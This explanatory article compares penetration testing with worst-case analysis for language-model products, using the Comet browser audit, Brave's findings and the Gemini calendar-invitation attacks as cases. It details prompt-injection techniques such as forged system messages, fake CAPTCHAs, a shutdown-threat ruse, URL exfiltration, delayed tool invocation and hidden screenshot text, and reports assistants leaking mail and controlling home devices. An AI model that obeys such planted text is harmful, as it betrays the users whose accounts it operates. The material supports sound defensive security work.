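# Penetration testing and worst-case analysis of language-model deployments

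## What the two methods ask, and why a language model is hard to test

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies now build these models into products that read mail, browse the web and operate other software. A language-model deployment is the whole product: the model, the developers' prompts (standing instructions), the data the model can read, the tools it can call, the permissions those tools have and the surrounding code. The deployment's security exposure is what an attacker could reach or cause through it, and how easily.

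Security engineers have two methods for estimating that exposure. In a penetration test, authorised attackers work on the system within an agreed scope, look for weaknesses and prove their effect, which can show that some harm is possible. In a worst-case analysis, the analyst tries to put a limit on the possible harm without attacking the system. The analyst assumes that one component, here the model, behaves exactly as an attacker would choose, and works out the greatest harm that could follow.

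An invented deployment will help to keep the two apart: a shop's assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds.

### A penetration test, phase by phase

Penetration testing goes back to the "tiger teams" that US government and industry sent against shared computers in the 1970s. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) defines it as testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. The aim is to prove that a vulnerability exists and show what happens when someone exploits it. According to IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, testers usually agree the scope, collect intelligence, scan the target, break in, document what an intruder could do from there, and report their evidence and recommendations. After the client makes repairs,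 testers check them in a retest.

In October 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit whose guidance many developers follow, adapted this sequence to generative AI. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, when the manual was still a draft open for public comment.

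Planning settles the objectives, the team's mix of skills and the rules of engagement. For the shop, those rules would state which mailboxes the testers may write to and whether they may trigger a real refund. During reconnaissance, the testers gather information about the system's design and defences; NeuralTrust's example is inferring the model's family from how it refuses unsafe requests. They then map every point at which an outsider can reach or influence the system. The shop's map would include the inbox, any attachments and the free-text notes on an order, as well as the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts of the system that are trusted to different degrees. The testers use this map and lists of known threats to plan their attacks. *AI security testing*, a separate guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, also places threat modelling before the design of attacks. A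 threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they can do, what they want and which parts of the system are trusted.

Exploitation is the attack itself. In the persistence phase, the testers find out whether a compromise outlasts a single chat session, for instance by corrupting the memory an assistant keeps between conversations, and whether they can push the system into actions it should not take. In impact assessment, they prove what the attack did by documenting what data came out, how far the damage extends and how severe it is on a consistent scale. Proof matters more than usual with a language model because it may write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, so testers need an entry in the payment log as evidence rather than the assistant's reply.

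NeuralTrust lists measures for the report such as the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their goal) and pass@k, which counts an attack as successful if at least one of *k* tries works. During remediation, each confirmed attack is paired with a rule for detecting it, and developers add the successful attacks to the automatic tests, so the retest is repeated whenever the software changes.

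Automated scanning is narrower. A vulnerability scanner compares a system with a library of known weaknesses, and NIST warns that application scanners raise many false alarms and miss real faults because they match patterns. The equivalent tool for language models sends a stock set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety policy. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) describes an OWASP guide for buyers of testing services that treats promises of "one-click" testing or complete coverage as warning signs. OWASP expects a human to verify every severe finding. It also marks down vendors who examine only the model's text and never its tool calls. In the shop example, such a vendor would read the assistant's replies but ignore the refunds.

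Red teaming is a wider term than penetration testing. It covers any adversarial testing, with or without a fixed scope and a report, so it includes informal attempts to get a chatbot to tell offensive jokes. OWASP's manual has "red teaming" in its title, but its eight phases are recognisably those of a penetration test, except that testers examine safety and robustness as well as security.

### The worst-case question

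A successful penetration test shows that a particular harm can happen and provides a record of it. An unsuccessful test is harder to interpret, because the system may be sound or the testers may have run out of time or ideas.

Worst-case analysis assumes that an attack succeeds and works out, without trying any prompts, how much damage it could do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the rule that, when a model calls tools, the impact of a successful attack is the worst an attacker could do with those tools. If the shop's refund tool accepts any amount and any bank account, the shop could lose everything in its payment account. If ordinary code outside the model caps each refund at the price of an existing order and pays only to the card that bought it, the worst outcome is a wave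 of undeserved refunds to real customers, possibly including the attacker.

OWASP has moved towards the same view. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads for OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks in language-model applications open with the advice "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". They tell developers to design the system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails.

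The limit holds only if the analyst's inventory is complete. If the order database also contains home addresses and the analyst forgot them, the calculated worst case is too mild, and someone testing the live system is more likely to notice the omission than someone reading the design documents. The analysis also gives no likelihood, so its result is the same whether the model goes wrong in half of all attacks or in a millionth of them. An organisation deciding whether to launch needs some idea of both the worst case and its likelihood, because it must accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after its protective measures. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

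### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack that makes all this necessary. Text from an attacker enters the model's input and works as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, and may never use the system directly. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the tool may then do so.

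Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They noted that earlier researchers had assumed the person prompting the model was its user. They used principles from computer security to classify the possible vulnerabilities, then demonstrated attacks on test applications they had built and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Their central point was that a model that retrieves outside content lets remote strangers affect its users.

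Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection but is not the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "jailbreaking" only for getting a model to violate its safety policy, whereas prompt injection can serve other ends, such as stealing data or misusing a tool. For example, a polite email from the shop's assistant containing another customer's order history would leak data without violating any content policy.

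Developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack, by keeping instructions apart from data, but they cannot simply do the same with a language model. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as part of its own command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

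A language model has no equivalent of the two slots. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email all arrive as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's only operation on that sequence is to predict the next token. Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to give such passages less weight. David C grants that these techniques make attacks harder, but sees them as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have it. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

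It is harder to say how often attackers succeed in practice. OWASP's 2026 ranking gave 75% of the weight to its experts' vote and 25% to 6,639 recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first but would not have made the list of ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against it, so few clean successes reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried or if victims had not noticed. Past incidents are therefore a poor substitute for examining the deployment itself.

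### Four properties of a fuzzy component

A fuzzy component is one whose output varies between runs, changes with the wording of the input, and has no complete specification to test against. A language model fits that description, and its supplier may also replace it while the rest of the product stays the same. Each of these properties makes it harder to test by ordinary methods.

A language model's output can vary between runs. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and most deployments pick one at random according to those probabilities. The same email can therefore produce a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday although nothing has changed. This undermines the *reproducible finding*, a list of steps that a client can repeat to see the fault. A tester can still reproduce a success rate, if not a single outcome, so the trade publication SC Media overstates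 the problem when it calls reproducible exploits impossible under standard methods. But measuring a rate takes many more runs. If a malicious email works one time in twenty, a tester who sends it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no success at all (0.95 to the tenth power), while an attacker who sends it to a thousand mailboxes can expect about fifty successes.

Fixes to a language model are hard to verify because wording that makes no difference to a human reader can change what the model does. A parameterised query repairs an SQL injection flaw for every possible input, and one retest confirms that the repair is in place. If a programmer blocks a suspicious phrase in incoming emails, however, a clean retest with the original attack shows only that this attack no longer works. David C warns against such filters because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Natanzi and Tang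 describe attackers who get past a safety filter by changing formatting, script, word boundaries or language while keeping the meaning intact, and the auditors of the Comet browser also found that wording had an effect. A deeper repair may mean retraining the model or redesigning the system, and the firm that deploys the model often cannot retrain it.

A language model is also hard to test because it has no specification. A tester of ordinary software decides whether a program passes or fails by comparing what it did with what its specification requires. One can write such a requirement for the refund tool in a line, but the model would need a rule that separates legitimate requests from injected ones in every email a customer might send, and the wording alone is not enough to tell them apart. "Please send the invoice to my accountant at this address" is an everyday request if it comes from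 the customer who owns the account and an attack if it comes from anybody else. The same string can also be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous where the model can write to a database, as Natanzi and Tang point out. Testers instead measure frequencies, such as the share of attempts that bypass a safeguard, and somebody then has to decide what frequency is acceptable without a specification that sets it.

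Finally, models change. When a deployment switches to a supplier's new version, attacks that failed last month may succeed, or the reverse. Ordinary software changes too, but its developers can usually read what changed and retest the affected parts, whereas a retrained model may behave differently on any input. So the tester no longer has a *result that stays valid*. SC Media recommends recording a baseline of behaviour at launch and repeating the adversarial tests periodically, and warns organisations against treating a one-off assessment as durable. It attributes the danger mainly to drift, a growing mismatch between the data a model meets in use and the data it was trained on. Replacing the model is a more obvious cause, and the automatic reruns in OWASP's remediation phase suit it well, though they repeat old attacks and may miss weaknesses that only new attacks would reveal.

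### Faults outside the model

Much of a deployment is still ordinary software with ordinary faults. Natanzi and Tang describe a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. Even with a perfectly safe model, a user may get documents he has no right to see, because the retrieval code never checks his permissions. A tester finds this fault the traditional way, by logging in as one customer and asking for another customer's order. The finding is reproducible, the requirement is clear, and once the check is added, it will block the request every time, however he words it.

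Excessive permissions are just as concrete, because an auditor can read them from a list. OWASP moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third in its 2026 list, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the main causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. If the shop's assistant only needs to look up orders but its database account can also delete them, that is already a fault, even if nobody has found a prompt that exploits it.

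Some developers replace a testable check in code with an untestable line in the prompt, such as "only discuss the customer's own orders." SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP advises against this. OWASP says developers should assume that outsiders can discover the prompt's hidden instructions, keep passwords and other secrets out of them, and never make them the only control on what each user may do.

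A tester can check the controls that are written in code without using the model. The tester sends the refund tool the calls that a compromised model would send, with the wrong customer, amount or account, and records which ones the code refuses.

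## A commissioned penetration test: the Comet browser audit

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its sidebar has an assistant that runs on a language model and can read the page the user has open, search the browsing history, and operate websites much as the user would. In April 2025, before Comet's launch, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack it. The firm published its account in February 2026 as *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

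### From trust zones to targets

The testers started with a threat model. Trail of Bits (2025) calls its method TRAIL, for Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle. The method extends a procedure that Mozilla used for single components to whole systems. The analysts and the client list the components in scope. They draw a trust boundary wherever a security control separates two components, or should, and group the components that share boundaries into trust zones. Then they pair the connections, especially those that cross a boundary, with the people who might abuse them, such as an outside attacker or a dishonest administrator. Working through these pairs, which the firm calls threat actor paths, keeps the analysts from overlooking a route of attack. Finally, they write threat scenarios, each describing how somebody could exploit one connection across one boundary.

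The firm divided Comet into two primary zones. The first is the user's machine, which holds browser profiles, browsing data and cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. The second is Perplexity's servers, which run the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools carry data between the zones when they fetch the content of a web address, control the browser or search its history.

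A malicious page could use the path in this diagram to steal the user's mail. When she asks for a summary, the page's text travels from her machine to the session on the server. If the text contains instructions and the model follows them, its tool calls travel back to her machine, where the browser carries them out with her cookies. A request to Gmail then looks the same as the user opening her own mail. The mail goes to the session, and one more tool call can send it to a stranger by loading a web address that contains the mail's text, because whoever runs the server at the other end can read everything in the address.

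Before they wrote any prompts, the testers knew they needed a page that would make the assistant read from a logged-in account and then visit an address they had chosen. The reasoning up to this point is the same as in a worst-case analysis. The attacks then showed whether the model would take those steps.

The two-zone diagram leaves out an important browser boundary, the same-origin policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner explain in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) that this policy prevents content from one website from reading or interacting with content from another. A malicious page in one tab therefore can't read the Gmail tab. But the browser's assistant can visit both, and if it follows instructions from the malicious page, it can send the user's email to the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven agentic browsers (browsers with an assistant that can act) and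 found that their designers made widely different choices about what the assistant is allowed to access.

### Four techniques, one result

Trail of Bits built five exploits. In each, the user asks the assistant to summarise a page the attacker controls, and the assistant sends the user's Gmail content to the attacker's server. The testers used four techniques, sometimes combining two.

The simplest technique was to give the assistant instructions for producing the summary. Text on the page described it as split into several pieces and gave directions for fetching and combining them. The assistant often complied, perhaps because these directions resembled the user's own request to summarise the page. The address for one piece redirected to Gmail, and combining the pieces meant sending the result to the attacker.

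Another technique was to invent a security check. One page had a fake CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots) that required the assistant to copy text from a second page. According to the page, the data would be deleted afterwards, and refusing would lead to a 24-hour lockout. On a different page, a "validator" had to approve all content before the assistant could summarize it. The validator captured the mail and returned a message that the content was safe, with 98% confidence.

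In the remaining two techniques, the testers forged the source of the text. They formatted passages on the page to look like system instructions from the developer or a message from the user. In one forged message, the supposed user said they had picked the wrong page, sent the assistant to another one and authorised that site to receive personal information. The second page relied on this authorisation. The assistant often acted on such forgeries, since an attacker can imitate a label as easily as any other text.

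In most of the exploits, the page did not need to mention Gmail because it included an address on the attacker's site that redirected the browser to Gmail. A filter that searched pages for references to email could have missed these exploits.

### The exploit that needed its typos

One of the five exploits split the page into pieces and added a forged system warning that the assistant risked being shut down if it failed. The first version contained three accidental misspellings. When the testers corrected them, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it, so Trail of Bits concluded that the exploit needed the misspellings to work.

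This is odd, because people learn to treat bad spelling as a sign of fraud. The firm offers no explanation. One guess is that the model had seen many forged warnings in training, and the misspellings, which break into different tokens, made this one look less familiar. But "needs" may be too strong, because the firm doesn't report how many times it ran each version, and the difference could be chance. With three runs of each version and three successes in total, all three successes would fall on the misspelled version one time in twenty even if spelling made no difference. If the misspelled version worked in all of ten runs and the corrected one in none of ten, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

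If the effect is real, the finding is fragile. An editor who tidies up the report destroys the evidence, and an engineer who retypes the attack may see the assistant refuse and close the ticket as not reproducible. The testers must therefore give the client the exact file, along with the model version, the settings, and the number of tries and successes for each variant.

The severity of such a finding is also hard to judge. In a full TRAIL review, the analysts assess both how severe a threat is and how hard it would be for various attackers to exploit. The harm here is the loss of a mailbox. One exploit's dependence on three particular typos is a weak reason for a low rating, because an attacker can generate a thousand misspelled variants with little effort and needs only one that works. The firm also reports no such condition for the other four exploits. It makes more sense to rate the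 severity of the path from web page to mailbox than that of any one text that exploits it, and to score the likelihood of an attack separately.

*Perplexing* (2025), by the security vendor ActiveFence, describes how hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. ActiveFence says Perplexity reassessed the flaw after the initial disclosure and raised its classification.

Checking a fix is even harder. Correcting the spelling in the attack stopped it from working, although nobody had fixed the product, so a vulnerable product could pass a retest that used a slightly inaccurate copy of the attack. A retest with an exact copy would show only whether that one wording still works.

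Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Perplexity and two universities, have since measured how misleading a replay can be. For *BrowseSafe++*, they collected prompt injections, most of them from live websites, and tested them in a sandbox on agents running seven different models. When replayed unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then had an automated attacker revise each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in all, and the success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

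Attacks on the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 40.57% of the tasks where the attacker only wanted to alter its answer, but on 7.90% of those where the attacker wanted to change something in an application. These figures do not measure Comet, but they suggest that a client who retests with only the old text may see a very low success rate even if a persistent attacker could still break the product.

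### What Brave found after the launch

Brave makes a competing browser and was developing its own assistant when two of its staff, Chaikin and Sahib, looked at Comet. Their paper, *Agentic Browser Security*, describes an attack that starts from a Reddit comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. When the user asks Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looks up the email address on the user's Perplexity account and requests a one-time login code. It then reads the code in the user's Gmail and posts both the address and the code as a reply to the comment, so the attacker can take over the account.

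The attacker in this case only needed permission to comment on someone else's web page, whereas the attacker in the audit owned the page. Comet had the familiar fault of passing part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity released a first fix two days later. Brave tested again on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the attack appeared to be patched, and Brave published the details on 20 August, a month after the browser's debut, according to Tom's Hardware. Brave later corrected its post to say that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again.

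Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it, which opened a different route for attack. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by the same two researchers, describes hiding instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background. A person would hardly notice the text, but Comet extracted it and the model treated it as a command. Brave reported the flaw on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Its timeline for the flaw lists no fix.

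### What Perplexity changed

For Perplexity's response, Trail of Bits refers readers to a company blog post and a research paper. The paper, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), appeared in late November and proposes a defence in several layers. Its threat model treats only the agent as trusted and everything from the web as untrusted. It includes attackers who control a whole site, as in the audit, and attackers who can only post on someone else's site, as in Brave's Reddit attack.

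In this design, developers flag every tool that can return outside content, including tools that read emails, calendar entries or uploaded files. Whenever the agent calls a flagged tool, a separate model scans the result for injected instructions. It scans the raw content rather than any summary by the agent, which an injection may already have influenced. The system splits long pages into pieces and blocks the whole page if any piece looks suspicious. The agent then receives a notice that explains the block without repeating the malicious text, which could still influence the agent.

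Trail of Bits had recommended that developers treat user input, system prompts and outside content as separate levels of trust. The flags mark outside content as untrusted, but the design then relies on a detector to identify which of it is dangerous. The detector caught 84.1% of attacks on the researchers' own test set. It did worse on attacks in unfamiliar parts of a page. When the researchers kept certain placements out of the training data, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.905 to 0.788. The design didn't cover images, so it offered no protection against the screenshot attack that Brave had published a month earlier.

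Chen and colleagues trained a detector for screenshots in 2026. Their results also support keeping detection separate from the agent's work. In 74.15% of the cases in which a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack when the researchers asked it to look for one.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) makes a fair objection to any defence of this type. Detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate them, and even a small failure rate may be too high for an agent with access to email or banking. Trail of Bits and Brave both recommend giving the agent fewer permissions as well. Brave also recommends that the browser ask the user to confirm any sensitive action, such as sending an email. Confirmation might have stopped the Reddit attack if the browser had counted posting a comment as sensitive. It would have done less against the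 exploits in the audit, which could send the user's mail out inside an ordinary web address, unless the browser also treated visits to unfamiliar addresses as sensitive.

### A gap in the test, an incomplete fix or a changed product?

In its post, Trail of Bits quotes Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, as saying that the firm's approach helped Perplexity "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet in July, a request to summarise a page gave a stranger access to a user's Gmail again.

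A gap in the test doesn't explain the Reddit attack well. The published exploits don't include a comment on someone else's site, but the testers had already demonstrated the essential steps, from the request for a summary to the mail leaving the account. A gap better explains the screenshot attack, because none of the four techniques involves an image. The testers may have missed it, or Perplexity may have left screenshots out of the scope or not yet built the feature in April.

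An incomplete fix seems the most likely explanation for the Reddit attack. Perplexity twice failed to fully fix the flaw that Brave reported, on 28 July and after the August disclosure. If it had handled the April findings the same way, by blocking only the attacks it had been shown, a new variant would probably get through. But this is an inference from how Perplexity handled a later report, and Polley's statement may be accurate for the five exploits.

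The product may also have changed. Trail of Bits attacked a pre-launch version, and in the following three months Perplexity could have replaced the model, rewritten its prompts or added tools, any of which might reopen a closed attack path. In *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), Trail of Bits gives clients the general advice to keep the list of trust zones and threat actors up to date as development continues.

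To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know which version the testers attacked, what scope they had agreed, what Perplexity fixed and how the launch version performed in a retest. The accounts from Trail of Bits and Brave don't include this information. Neither firm is neutral, since Perplexity paid Trail of Bits and competes with Brave.

### How often, and how many more

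Five working exploits prove that, in April 2025, someone who controlled a web page could obtain a Comet user's mail when the user asked for a summary. They don't measure how often the attack would succeed. Trail of Bits writes that the assistant would "often" follow a given kind of instruction, which could mean three times in ten or nine times in ten. Without a rate, it is hard to tell whether a later version is safer.

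The number of undiscovered paths is even harder to estimate. Independent teams kept finding new entry points in Comet, whereas repeated discovery of the same flaws might have suggested that few remained. Besides the Reddit comment and the screenshot, the entry points included a crafted link. Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company LayerX, in which a single web address injected a prompt and gave access to applications that Comet could reach. These teams worked on later versions than the auditors did, so their findings can't be used to estimate how many paths the audit missed.

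The Comet exploits fit a diagnosis that Trail of Bits reached after attacking several agentic browsers. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the firm names inadequate isolation as the root cause, which would remain if a company only blocked such exploits one at a time.

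## A scored risk analysis: calendar and email attacks on Gemini assistants

The Comet audit showed that certain attacks worked, but a company deciding what to fix first also needs a scale for comparing threats. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants and scored each threat. They adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, to fit a private person who uses Gemini on the web, on a phone or through Google Assistant to read mail, keep a calendar and control home appliances.

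The analyst first lists the user's assets and the likely attackers, then describes the threats and rates the impact and likelihood of each. A matrix converts each pair of ratings into a level of risk. Finally, the analyst scores the threats again, assuming that defences are in place, to find the residual risk.

### Assets, attackers and the way in

The assets include the user's personal data, the applications the assistant can open, and devices such as connected windows. Nassi and colleagues add the user's "mode and mood", meaning a live picture of the user, their location and their state of mind. A company's inventory would probably leave this out, but including it allows the analysis to count abuse that the assistant reads aloud as a harm.

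The attackers are ordinary people, such as a boss or spouse who wants to know where the user is, a burglar, a marketer or an obsessive fan. They need only ordinary equipment and the victim's email address. They send a calendar invitation or an email with instructions in its title, or share a document, and wait for the user to ask Gemini about meetings, mail or files. Some calendar settings block invitations from strangers, but the researchers say that most users probably keep the default setting, and that these settings would not block a spouse or colleague.

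Google had already built a barrier against this kind of attack. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each task and hands parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and agents do not share their working context. The calendar agent therefore cannot open a window in the home, even if it reads a malicious event title with an instruction to do so.

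But the calendar agent passes its output, including the malicious title, to the orchestrator. The researchers worded their instructions to take effect only after the user's next ordinary remark, such as "thanks". The orchestrator then started the home agent itself. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had published this technique earlier as "delayed tool invocation".

### Fourteen threats in five classes

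*Short-term context poisoning* changes what the assistant says during one session. In the experiments, Google Assistant read out abuse when the user asked about meetings, and Gemini recommended an investment on Kickstarter when the user thanked it. The same method could send users to a phishing site. *Long-term memory poisoning* changes the information Gemini saves about a user, so that Gemini spreads disinformation in later sessions as well.

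In *tool misuse*, the attacker uses the tools of the same agent that read the malicious text. In one example, when the user asked for the week's events, the calendar agent deleted one at random.

The effects became physical with *automatic agent invocation*, in which an attack crosses from one agent to another. Gemini opened the apartment's windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights after the user thanked it for reading out the calendar.

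*Automatic app invocation* extends the attack to other applications on an Android phone. Gemini opened the browser at an address the attackers controlled, which revealed the phone's approximate location and started a file download. In other runs, the address contained the titles of six meetings or the subject of an email, so opening it sent that information to the attackers. Gemini also launched Zoom, joined the attackers' meeting and streamed video of the user. The last threat in this class is a worm that would steal a victim's contacts and email itself to them.

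Nassi and colleagues count 14 demonstrated attacks but describe no separate experiment for three of them. For disinformation, they rely on Rehberger's earlier demonstration, and they present phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they carried out. They ran all their experiments on their own accounts.

### Scoring the open window

The window attack shows how the scoring works. The analyst rates impact on four factors, each with five levels from negligible to critical. The financial impact of an open window is negligible because the user loses no money. The operational impact is minor because the user can close the window again. The safety impact is severe because a burglar could climb in. The researchers rate the privacy impact as critical because someone could photograph the resident at home. The overall impact is the highest of the four ratings, so it is critical.

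Taking the highest rating is sensible because an average can hide a serious harm. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied OWASP's general risk-rating method to language models, and that method averages the impact factors. Email theft is critical for privacy but negligible on the other three factors. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 4, its average is 1, which would rate it as minor.

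For likelihood, Nassi and colleagues do use an average. They score six factors from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks:

- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough
- expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree or similar skill
- window of opportunity: 3, because the attack can start at any time
- knowledge: 2, because the attacker needs the victim's email address
- preparation time: 3, for less than a day
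- user interaction: 2, because the user must make a common request, such as asking about meetings

The scores total 15 and average 2.5. An average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely", and in the matrix a very likely attack with a critical impact is a critical risk.

An average lets easy conditions make up for a nearly impossible one. An attack that needed the assistant's internal design, which scores 0 for knowledge, but was otherwise as easy as possible would also average 2.5 and count as very likely, although hardly anyone could carry it out. An attacker has to meet all the conditions at once, so the hardest one should count more than the others.

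None of the six factors measures how often the model follows the injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues filmed their attacks working but give no success rates. A malicious title that opened the window in one attempt out of twenty would get the same score of 2.5 as one that opened it every time. The scale comes from an industry whose components mostly behave the same way each time, and it doesn't account for components that vary.

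The likelihood and impact in the score also describe different events. The likelihood is the chance that the window opens, but the impact assumes that a burglar or a photographer is standing outside when it does. No factor in the score covers the chance that someone is there.

Thirteen of the 14 threats are rated "very likely" because the attacker does almost the same thing each time. The other, phishing, is rated "likely" because the victim must also type in a password or card number. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on impact, which makes the analysis closer to a worst-case analysis than its two-part score suggests.

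### Seventy-one per cent or seventy-three

The researchers' main finding is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Their own list has four critical risks, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so 10 of 14 threats, or 71%, are high or worse. The summary table lists the Zoom attack twice, once through the calendar and once through email, so 11 of its 15 rows, or 73%, are high or worse.

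The paper is also slightly inconsistent about disinformation, whose impact is rated minor in the text but negligible in the table. The published risk rating, low, follows from the table; a minor impact would have made it medium. Neither discrepancy changes the overall assessment.

The percentage is a share of the threats the researchers listed, so it depends on how they divided the list. If they had counted the boiler and the lights as one threat to home appliances, the figure would be 9 of 13, or 69%. It does not measure the share of users at risk or the share of attacks that succeed.

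The judgement that most of these threats were serious is more robust than the number. If an analyst took four points off every threat's likelihood total, all ten would still be rated high or worse. The window attack, for example, would drop to 11 points, an average of 1.83, which is "likely", and its risk would fall only from critical to very high.

### Residual risk and a single point

For the final step, Nassi and colleagues assume that developers have added a set of defences:

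- Context isolation keeps one agent's context away from the others.
- Chaining prevention stops one request from setting off a series of agents or tools without the user's approval.
- Input and output checks use fixed rules, such as a list of offensive words.
- Control-flow integrity restricts what the assistant may do after it has read outside content, or makes it ask the user first.
- A/B testing runs a request with and without the outside content, and asks the user to confirm if the outcomes differ.

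They then estimate what an attacker would need to get past these defences.

| Factor | Score before | Score after | Reason for the later score |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 | A cluster of graphics processors |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 | Doctoral-level skill in AI |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | Still unlimited |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | Details of how the defences work |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 | Several months |
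| User interaction | 2 | 2 | Still a common request |
| **Average** | **2.50** | **1.17** | |

The new average is 7/6, or about 1.17, which counts as "unlikely" because it is just under the limit of 1.2. The six most serious threats fall to medium risk, and the researchers conclude that the residual risk ranges from very low to medium.

One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, which is "moderately likely". That could happen if the attacker needed a single server rather than a cluster, or three weeks rather than several months. The last column below shows the risks the same matrix would then give.

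| Threat | Impact | Risk without defences | Residual risk (1.17) | With one more point (1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Moderate | High | Low | Medium |
| Spam | Minor | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium | High |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Minor | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Opening windows | Critical | Critical | Medium | High |
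| Switching on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low | Medium |
| Switching lights | Moderate | High | Low | Medium |
| Downloading a file | Minor | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Locating the user | Moderate | High | Low | Medium |
| Streaming video of the user | Critical | Critical | Medium | High |
| Stealing meeting details | Severe | Very high | Medium | High |
| Stealing emails | Critical | Critical | Medium | High |
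| Worm | Critical | Critical | Medium | High |

Six of the 14 threats would then remain high, though phishing may not belong among them. It got 0 for user interaction in the first scoring, but in the second the researchers gave every class of threat a 2. If phishing had kept its 0, the extra point would leave it at medium.

A result this close to the limit needs good evidence for each score, but there is little. Nassi and colleagues reasoned about what a bypass would take without attacking an assistant that had these defences. They gave all five classes identical scores although the defences differ. They rely on all five measures against automatic app invocation but only one against tool misuse, a rule that the user must confirm before the same agent can use another tool. It is hard to see why that rule alone would force an attacker to find a computing cluster and spend months on the work.

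The lower scores are for the researchers' own proposals. The abstract describes these scores as a response to "deployed mitigations", so a reader could easily mistake them for a rating of what Google did.

### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to address them. In a statement of 26 June, printed in the paper, Google says it put several layers of defence in place for all users before the findings became public. These included having Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, handling suspicious links more strictly, and filtering what Gemini read with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise malicious instructions.

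The confirmations resemble one part of the researchers' control-flow proposal. The classifiers depart from the researchers' advice to use fixed rules, which they recommended partly because such rules are harder to fool with adversarial inputs. Google says it checked its work by rerunning the original attacks "along with numerous variations", which is better than replaying the old text alone, but it gives no success rates. It also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on working products.

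### The bypass by notification

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, works for the security company SafeBreach. On 17 August 2025, less than eight weeks after Google's statement, he reported a way to bypass the new defences, which he describes in SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026).

Yair changed the entry point from calendar invitations to phone notifications. Gemini can read these aloud on Android, so anyone able to send the victim a text, WhatsApp or Slack message could include instructions for the model. These instructions could control what Gemini said, for example by making it announce a false message from the victim's manager. Gemini could also attribute the false message to the first real sender it found in the queue, so the attacker did not need to know any of the victim's contacts.

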